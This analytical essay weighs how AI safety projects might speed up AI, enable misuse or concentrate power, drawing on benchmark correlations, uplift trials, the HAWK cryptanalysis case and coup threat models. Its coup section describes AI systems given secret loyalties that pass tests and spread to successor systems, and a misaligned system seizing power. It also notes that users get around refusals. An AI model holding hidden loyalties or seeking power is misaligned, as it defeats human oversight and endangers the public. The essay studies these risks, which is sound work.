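| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | How well answers match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
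| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mainly tracked capabilities. This allows what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, in which developers present a more capable model as a safer one. The paper gives the example of Google DeepMind, which reported its score on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result. Scores on that part correlate at 76.8% with capabilities, and the benchmark's makers had included it only for comparison.

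The choice of measure can greatly affect the correlation. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it combines calibration and accuracy, while the purer measure of calibration in the table has a 20.1% correlation.

These correlations don't show that raising a score speeds up AI. They come from comparing different models, which vary widely in size and training, whereas a safety project usually tries to improve a given model. A method that makes one model more truthful without making it more capable is safety progress, even if TruthfulQA scores mostly track capabilities across models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can hold the model constant, but say that such norms have often failed. The study also left out transparency, detection of unusual inputs and other areas without established benchmarks.

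The results matter as much for estimating a project's benefit as for estimating its harm. If a safety score rises anyway as models grow, a project that aims to raise it may add little. The simplest check is to apply the project's method to a fixed model and report the model's safety and capabilities before and after.

### Is earlier worse?

These estimates matter only if it matters when powerful AI arrives. The usual view is that an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, and even people building such systems say so. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as favouring an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up. Jack Clark's newsletter reprints a 2026 statement that asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.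 Its signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not get faster when AI does.

The harm done by losing a week depends on what people would have done with it. Christiano thought that bringing forward the public excitement over ChatGPT by a week did not do major harm, partly because little work on AI risk was going on in 2018, when that week would have been lost. This is right if safety work depends mainly on the state of AI, because people then lose a week with primitive systems and have as much time as before with every later one. But new laws, new institutions and the growth of the safety field depend partly on how much time passes, whatever the state of AI. For these, the lost week comes just before powerful AI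 arrives, when a week is most useful.

Christiano also argued that faster progress later partly makes up for a delay, because computing power and money build up in the meantime. Suppose that AI products are disappointing, and companies spend $1 billion on their largest training runs although they could afford $100 billion, while chips continue to improve. When somebody shows what larger models can do, companies can raise their spending a hundredfold within a few years, and AI may change faster than anyone can study it. If they had already been spending $10 billion, they could raise it only tenfold. Christiano therefore preferred that the first training run to produce transformative AI cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. He thought these considerations cancel most of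 the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

This argument applies to delays in spending but not to delays in making chips, which leave no stock of unused chips. It also gets weaker as companies approach the limit of what they can afford, and Alphabet's plans for 2026 suggest that there is much less room left for a sudden rise in spending. The argument still has some force because, as Critch points out, a late breakthrough could use all the accumulated computing power at once. But a week of acceleration probably does more harm now than it did in 2018, because companies have less unspent money and more safety work would be lost in that week.

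The relative timing of technologies may matter more than the overall pace. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which means bringing protective technologies forward relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in week 100 and a safeguard against it in week 130. A project that brings the capability forward by one week and the safeguard by ten shortens the unprotected period from 30 weeks to 21, even though it would look harmful if judged only by acceleration.

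The calculation is less clear when the same technology both protects and endangers people. For example, AI that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Building such a system early could be good or bad, depending on whether defenders can use it before attackers get it. A safeguard does not shorten the unprotected period until someone installs it.

### When AI does the research

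AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which makes estimates from 2023 less reliable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would let outsiders follow this change. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

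AI can do more of the work without making it proportionally faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's risk report for August described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The choice of what to do next may also be shifting to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that used difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

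These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders have had trouble checking them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

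By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, summarises the finding, which comes from DeepMind's safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's work. DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. The 30% difference in pace was not statistically significant. Argon itself was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. DeepMind based its conclusion about research speed largely on a survey of 12 senior staff.

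Mathur reports that by the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the recent leap in the company's models to AI's help in building them. The pace may have changed in six weeks, or he may have been describing an effect that the October index was too noisy to confirm. He also has a commercial reason to describe progress as fast. For now, a range from no speed-up to somewhat less than a doubling seems reasonable for the leading companies.

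For safety projects, the important change is that alignment work can now speed up research directly. A method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably used to help mainly by making products more valuable. Now it also helps the agents that do the research. Suppose that such a method makes agents 10% faster, and that they do a share f of a company's research. If the other work takes as long as before and the tasks follow one after another, the whole speeds up by

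1 / (1 − f + f/1.1) − 1

With f at 1%, roughly Claude's share in February, the speed-up is 0.09%. With f at 26%, it is 2.4%, more than 25 times as much. A 2.4% speed-up that lasts a year gains the company about nine days. The true figure could well be lower, because people have to supervise the agents and experiments have to wait for computing power.

Automation also shortens the time before someone else would make most discoveries. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If they or a rival's agents would have found the same method a month later, the gain falls from nine days to less than one. A single project may therefore have a larger effect than in 2023, but for a shorter time.

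Part of that effect goes to safety research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. When computing served safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so the real safety shares may be higher. The 12% figure is some evidence against the fear that automation will help capabilities more than safety, although computing power measures effort, not results. Even at 12%, a project that improved all of Anthropic's agents equally would mostly speed up capabilities work. A tool useful only for safety experiments would avoid most of that side effect.

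## Estimating how far the work helps people misuse AI

A project can help people who want to do harm even if it doesn't change the pace of AI. In alignment research, this is the bad principal problem that Guest and colleagues described.

### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) apply this worry to AGI, which they define as AI that does every kind of mental work much better than people. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to seek them, and it might be capable enough to take control from humanity. If the AGI is aligned, the people it serves could use it to dominate everyone else, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone deserves to be trusted with so much power. Better alignment increases this second danger, because nobody can carry out a long plan with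 a system that doesn't reliably follow it.

They consider two objections to the claim that misaligned AGI would probably take over. The first is that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power for most goals, since seizing it has drawbacks and more specialised methods may work better. They reply that a far superior system could take over easily, that many goals have no natural stopping point, and that the system could seek power while also using more direct methods. The second objection is that AGI may have no fixed goal, only a mixture of habits triggered by particular situations. They reply that AGI should be able to plan, and that training may produce power-seeking habits anyway because they are useful. They accept that such a system, or one with limited goals, might be less dangerous.

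Whether aligning an AGI makes misuse more likely depends partly on whom it is aligned with. If it served everyone whose interests matter morally, it would not neglect anyone's interests. A system whose goals change whenever its owner's do is also easier to misuse than one whose goals merely match its owner's today, because the owner can keep giving it new plans. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that we don't logically have to choose between catastrophic misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and that the effect of alignment work on misuse must be studied separately for each technique.

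They think some influential techniques probably make misuse more likely. RLHF makes a model more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone looking for dangerous information. Developers also use it to train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around these refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals altogether. In constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF, an AI model gives the feedback instead of people. Its inventors acknowledged in 2022 that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and can make the model less honest as easily as more honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so the people best placed to abuse it are developers, people who steal a model, and users of open-weight models.

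Robustness research does better on their account because it tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, without giving anyone finer control over that behaviour. They also see promise in AI control, meaning safeguards that work even if the model tries to get round them. Governance may avoid the tradeoff more often than technical work, since less racing between companies, outside risk assessments and clear liability should reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. They do not advise giving up on alignment, because a technique that makes misuse more likely may still prevent more harm than it causes.

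Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung seem right about the direction of the effect, but they don't estimate its size, which may be small for a single project. Companies make models helpful because customers pay for it, so one more paper on helpfulness may add almost nothing to what criminals can do. A cheap new way to retrain open-weight models could add much more, because it would reach people who aren't supervised by any company.

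### An estimate in parts

To estimate the size, it helps to split the harm into parts:

net harm from misuse = (people who would try × change in their chance of success × harm per success) − harm that defenders prevent with the same work

Suppose a team that tests AI models' hacking skills releases its testing software. A thousand criminals a year try to break into companies, and the software raises their chance of success from 10% to 11%. If each success costs the victims $2 million, the added harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $2 million = $20 million a year. If defenders use the same software to repair flaws that would have cost $30 million a year, the release reduces harm by $10 million a year overall.

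The formula assumes that the number of people who try stays the same, but easier tools may attract more. If another 100 criminals try, there are 1,100 × 0.11 = 121 successes a year instead of 100. The added harm is then $42 million, and the release does $12 million more harm than good. The team could restrict the software to approved users, although this gives power to whoever approves them.

The benefit to defenders also depends on how fast they can fix flaws. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Attackers may gain more than defenders if the software's maintainers can't keep up.

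Catastrophic misuse needs a separate estimate from ordinary crime, because an average over both would depend mostly on a guess about the rare catastrophic case. Very few people want to kill millions, and almost none of them could, but a single success might do more harm than all the ordinary crime counted in the estimate.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the change in people's chance of success, measured against what they could already do. In the example, blaming the software for every successful attack by its users would mean counting 11 percentage points instead of 1, which would raise the estimate from $20 million to $220 million.

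Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study compare people who have only ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people who have the AI as well. The people with ordinary tools supply the baseline, which tests by hired attackers rarely include. The results for the AI alone show whether its users add anything or just pass on its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio:

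U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which is treated as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

The ratio of two success rates makes studies easier to compare, but estimating harm requires the difference between them. An increase from 1 success in 100,000 attempts to 5 is a fivefold uplift that adds four successes. An increase from 20% to 40% is only a twofold uplift, but it adds 20,000 successes in the same number of attempts.

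The baseline also rises over time. Open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, so help that a closed model gives today may be available to everyone within a year. A project that releases the same help now adds only the harm done in the meantime. But small increases can compound into a large one. If each of ten successive releases raises the chance of successful misuse by a tenth, every team can truthfully report a small uplift, even though the ten releases together have multiplied the chance by about 2.6.

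### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters turned off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

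On the study's main measure, four people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

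AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of such a threshold, and the trial makes an uplift that large look unlikely for these novices and models.

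For the three central tasks, the pooled estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI, that interval corresponds to a change of between −2 and +9 percentage points. These figures can't be used directly to estimate real misuse. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one process, so a real attempt would fail more often with or without AI. The trial also measured the combined effect of every model the participants could use, and a single safety project would be responsible for only a small part of that effect.

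AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also did better than experts who had the internet but no AI. The two studies used models from about the same period, so the results probably differ because written answers are of limited help with work that requires practised manual and visual skills.

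The AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Uplift could therefore rise without any new model if people learn to rely on AI more skilfully or let it do more of the work.

### A flaw found before anyone relied on the system

The HAWK case shows how the same research can serve attackers or defenders. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that recipients can check they are genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

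Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped organise the work. The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, this cuts the expected computation needed for a break by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's efficiency advantage.

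Nobody was using HAWK, so an attacker could not have harmed anyone with this finding. Defenders benefited, because a weak scheme might otherwise have become a standard. Anthropic told the designers in June and published in July. A project can decide in advance whether to delay publication in this way.

The harder question is about the skill that the case revealed, which could also find flaws in systems that billions of people already use. Anthropic asks universities, governments and industry to help answer it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, says that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly than people had and did not need fundamentally new mathematics. If so, other capable models could probably do similar work soon, and one company's restraint would delay misuse only briefly. The cryptographer is hopeful because the world is now choosing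 its next generation of public-key methods, which is the best time to discover flaws. That seems right for new methods, but people will depend on the old ones until they replace them.

Defenders may also have to do more checking than attackers. A second result, on a weakened form of a widely used cipher, took Mythos about a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to confirm. Anyone can check the HAWK attack in a few hours by running it, and an attacker with a working break could check it the same way.

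Neither the trial nor the HAWK case can show how much later models will help. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The HAWK case shows at least what one model could do in mid-2026, but it does not measure uplift because Anthropic did not report how human experts would have done with the same time and money. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks. This could work for computer tasks, but laboratory work would need many more trials, since the models that did so well on Zhang and colleagues' problems had little measurable effect in the laboratory.

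### The precedent of dangerous pathogen research

Biologists had a similar dispute about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of this work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and quantified the risk for influenza.

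They started with records of US laboratories that handle dangerous agents, which showed four accidental infections at the relevant safety level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. They put the chance that an infection would spread around the world at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. A pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of about 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The result was an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They print the low figure for deaths in a pandemic as 2 million, apparently by mistake. Their inputs give about 17 million, which fits the final figure of 2,000.)

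Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records and concluded that his own laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. For a laboratory with ten workers, his highest estimate is about 40 million times lower than theirs. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Fouchier's change to the estimate | Reduces the risk by a factor of about |
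|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none), per worker instead of per laboratory | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment and trained staff | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's estimate. If an event has not been observed in n years, its rate could still be as high as 3/n with 95% confidence, so zero infections in 2,044 years does not show a rate below 1 in 2,044. The original 0.2% already included laboratories that vaccinate and treat their staff, so Fouchier counted some of those benefits twice. They called the factors of 10 for containment and 100 for quarantine arbitrary,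 and thought that drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's most important objection is that several safeguards can fail together. Quarantine and prompt treatment work only if someone notices the infection. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two 100-fold reductions apply to only nine-tenths of cases and together reduce the risk about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold. They cite three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. Fouchier's precautions would not have protected the people who received it.

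They also accused Fouchier of using different assumptions for risks and benefits. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people, which lowers the risk. But a main reason for the experiments was to learn which viruses might spread among people, so the same assumption also lowers the benefit.

Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory can be much safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some weight to his precautions. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument is stronger, because most of the difference rests on factors that nobody had measured. The risk of a whole field also matters more than the risk of its best laboratory. Klotz (2015) argued in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* that the expected deaths would be too many even if every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier's.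 In one of his illustrations, a pandemic has only a 0.003% chance of happening but could kill 140 million people, which gives about 4,200 expected deaths.

The dispute did lead to better estimates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises a later assessment by Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in such US research at 0.002% to 0.1%, and judged deliberate misuse about as serious. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 after setting up an oversight framework, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. Some critics also proposed a test that does not need a precise estimate. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics. Under the code, an experiment that endangers human life is acceptable only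 if its benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could provide them.

Estimates of AI misuse will probably be less certain than estimates of accidents, which leave records. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health, notes that the risk of deliberate misuse is especially hard to estimate because the people responsible are unpredictable. A team can still avoid the mistake of multiplying the effects of safeguards that could all fail together. Suppose that identity checks, refusals and monitoring each cut misuse of an AI model tenfold. Multiplying these effects gives a thousandfold reduction. But if there is a 5% chance that someone steals the model and escapes all three safeguards, the expected reduction is only about twentyfold.

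## Estimating who gains power from the work

A safety project that neither speeds up AI nor helps criminals can still do harm by giving somebody power that others can no longer check. Alignment, for example, makes an AI system more loyal to whoever runs it, which creates the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. Fear of dangerous AI can justify secrecy, and a company that hides a model's abilities from criminals also hides them from journalists, courts and voters. The same fear can lead people to support a single central project because they think a race between several would be reckless. Engineers who want governments to enforce limits on AI may also build tools for monitoring everyone's computing, which a later government could use against its opponents.

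### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that can do their work removes this check, because whoever controls it no longer needs their consent.

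People's ability to refuse to join a plot can matter a lot. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. In reality, a soldier is more likely to refuse if others seem ready to, so the true figures could be very different.

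Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. Second, the head of an AI company could build secret loyalty into its systems, so that they behave normally in tests while serving that person's hidden aims. If AI systems design their successors, a few compromised ones could pass the loyalty on, eventually to the systems an army uses. Third, a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than the group's opponents at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step.

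Their safeguards are meant to restore the missing check. AI systems should refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, and companies should hold their own leaders to rules against such misuse. Auditors should look for secret loyalties. Companies should share their strongest systems with several groups, so that the people who oversee a government have AI as good as the government's. Governments should limit their own use of AI by law, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

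The argument applies fully only to AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, which today's systems cannot do. But the check these people provide can weaken long before AI replaces most of them. If a security service needs 50 people to read private messages instead of 5,000, there are 4,950 fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist.

Work that makes an AI-enabled coup easier may also raise the risk that AI itself takes over. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If so, this complicates the choice for people who might accept a higher risk of a human coup in return for a lower risk of AI takeover.

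### Five questions about power

The size of this harm is harder to estimate than the size of misuse, but a similar formula helps:

added risk = chance that someone tries × increase in their chance of success × chance that nobody can undo it

Suppose there is a 4% chance that some future government will try to make itself impossible to remove. A monitoring system would raise the government's chance of success from 10% to 15%, and there is a 50% chance that nobody could undo the result. The system then adds 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. The last factor is included because a government that loses power a few years later has not permanently taken away people's control over their future. As with misuse, the tool may also tempt people who otherwise wouldn't try.

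Nobody has good data on any of these inputs. Someone assessing a project can still make the guesses less arbitrary by answering five questions:

- Who could do something new? The answer should name an office or a person, because "the government" could mean a regulator, a general or whoever holds the passwords.
- Whose consent would they no longer need? These are the people who can block an abuse today by refusing to take part.
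- Who could see what they do, and contest it? A right to sue is of little use to someone who never learns what happened.
- Could others reverse it, and how long would that take?
- What happens if the controllers change? It helps to imagine the system in the hands of the politician or executive whom the assessor trusts least.

For most projects, these questions take a few minutes to answer and the answers give little cause for worry. A paper on making AI models better calibrated, for example, hardly changes whose consent anyone needs. The questions matter much more for projects meant to control AI development, such as the two in this table.

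| Question | Computing controls for an international agreement | A single national AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do something new? | Officials could see, and perhaps stop, any large training run | The project's leaders, and the officials above them, would direct the strongest AI |
| Whose consent would they no longer need? | Data-centre owners | Rival companies and, as AI takes over the work, most of the staff |
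| Who could see and contest it? | The other country's inspectors, and courts if companies can appeal | A few officials and legislators with security clearance |
| Could others reverse it? | They could repeal rules quickly, but chips with built-in controls last for years | Only slowly, once rivals have lost their staff and chips |
| What if the controllers change? | A government that leaves the agreement keeps its own monitoring system | The new leaders inherit everything |

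### Computing controls

Who gains power from computing controls depends mostly on details that engineers and negotiators choose. A system that only reports large training runs gives officials information, but if it can also switch off chips, they could use it against a domestic critic as well as against a country that breaks the agreement. The designers could require several independent bodies to approve any shutdown. They could also make the system reveal only whether a run exceeds the limit, and have it stop working when the agreement ends. Such protections are more secure if they are built into the hardware and the treaty than if they are only an agency's current policy, which a new director can quickly change.

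Controls could also make power less concentrated. If the United States and China can't check on each other, each has reason to fear that the other is secretly far ahead, and to develop its own AI quickly under tight central control. The pact that War on the Rocks describes, with training runs declared in advance, would give both less reason to do this.

The monitoring tools can be built without the treaty that this benefit depends on. American lawmakers are already working on location tracking for exported chips without one. An engineer who joins a tracking project in the hope of a treaty should therefore also estimate the project's effect if no treaty follows. In that case, one government would have the tools, and no foreign inspectors would be watching how it used them. But if the government would build tracking anyway, the engineer may do more good by adding protections than by staying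 away.

### A single national project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. Its conclusion is that it's very unclear whether merging would be good overall, with a tentative guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought also published the report on coups, so the two are not independent evidence.

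Supporters of a merger hope it would make the race with China less dangerous. A country with a large lead has less reason to hurry, so Forethought points out that speeding up American development could give the United States more time to go slowly later. Combining all Western computing power might produce such a lead. But Forethought also warns that a single project might innovate less, and that China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. It adds that leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. The effect on theft is also uncertain, because one project is probably easier to guard but China might try harder to steal from it.

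Merging might also make a misaligned AGI less likely, since every separate project is another chance for somebody to build one. And a monopoly might develop AI much more slowly, because it would have no domestic rival to beat. These two arguments are strong for someone who thinks misalignment is by far the largest danger. They are weaker if the merged project exists to win a race, since it would then have both a monopoly and a reason to hurry.

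Forethought concludes that people should try to improve whichever arrangement comes about, rather than make a single project more likely. That seems right, and it is useful for choosing jobs. Designing independent oversight for a national project can do good whether or not the project was a good idea, while lobbying to create one relies on the judgment that it is a good idea, which even sympathetic analysts can't make with confidence.

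One proposal would limit the central project to pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Private companies would then compete to turn the pre-trained model into products. The project could not sell services, charge monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying, so its leaders would gain much less power. But it is not clear that anyone could enforce these limits on an organisation that holds the world's strongest model.

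An international project would divide control among governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to combining a monopoly on AGI with limits that keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Because the first AGI project might in effect become a world government, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares, under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

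A temporary arrangement answers the question about reversal well only if somebody can make it end. Once the project has much stronger AI than anyone else, its members may have to rely on its leaders' willingness to step down. The arrangement would be safer if different members held things the project could not do without, such as the chips or part of the key needed to run the model.

### Open release or restricted access

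Measures that reduce the risk of either misuse or concentrated power often increase the risk of the other. If a team publishes a model's weights (the numbers a computer needs to run it), no company or government can control who uses the model, but nobody can stop a terrorist from using it either. If the team restricts access, it can turn the terrorist away, but whoever decides who gets access gains power.

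The strongest argument for open release comes from the coup scenario. A small group with powerful AI is most dangerous when nobody else has anything comparable. With open weights, opposition parties, courts, small countries and rival companies can all run the same model, and no supplier can cut them off during a political crisis. Outside researchers can also check the model for hidden loyalties without asking the developer's permission. Restrictions that seem reasonable now may not seem so under a later government.

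The best argument for restricting access to a model is that its developer can still release the weights later, but can't recall them once thousands of people have copied them. Published weights reach even the few people who would use the model for mass murder. They also spread power less evenly than they seem to, because running a million copies of a model takes an enormous number of chips. A government or large company therefore gains far more from a published model than a citizen with one computer does.

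The choice between openness and restriction should depend on what the model can do. If a system is useful mainly for writing and ordinary programming, the risk of misuse is small and the case for openness is strong. Restriction seems clearly better for a system that could help design a pandemic virus, at least until defences exist. The difficult cases are systems that are good at hacking or AI research, because exclusive control of them is dangerous too.

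Anthropic's release of its Mythos model is an example of restricted access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company briefed senior officials, announced in April 2026 that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity work, and later extended access to government partners. This gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, but it also let a private company decide who could defend themselves first.

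Several designs could reduce the conflict. A developer could give early access to defenders chosen by published criteria, let rejected applicants appeal, and set a date for wider release. It could also give full access to groups that don't answer to one another, such as a legislature's auditors, universities in several countries and a competitor, which would lead to much less misuse than publishing the weights. Forethought suggests that international projects should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research and development, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. This may not be technically feasible, because a system that plans and programs well enough for other purposes may also be good at AI research.

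All these designs depend on who grants access. For example, if the groups with full access all need the same government's approval, that government can still shut out its opponents.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought in public over who decides how the military may use AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables surveillance that existing law does not address. Its chief executive, Dario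 Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers that could endanger its systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

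Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had not given the company a fair chance to respond, and had no authority to impose a boycott on contractors. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

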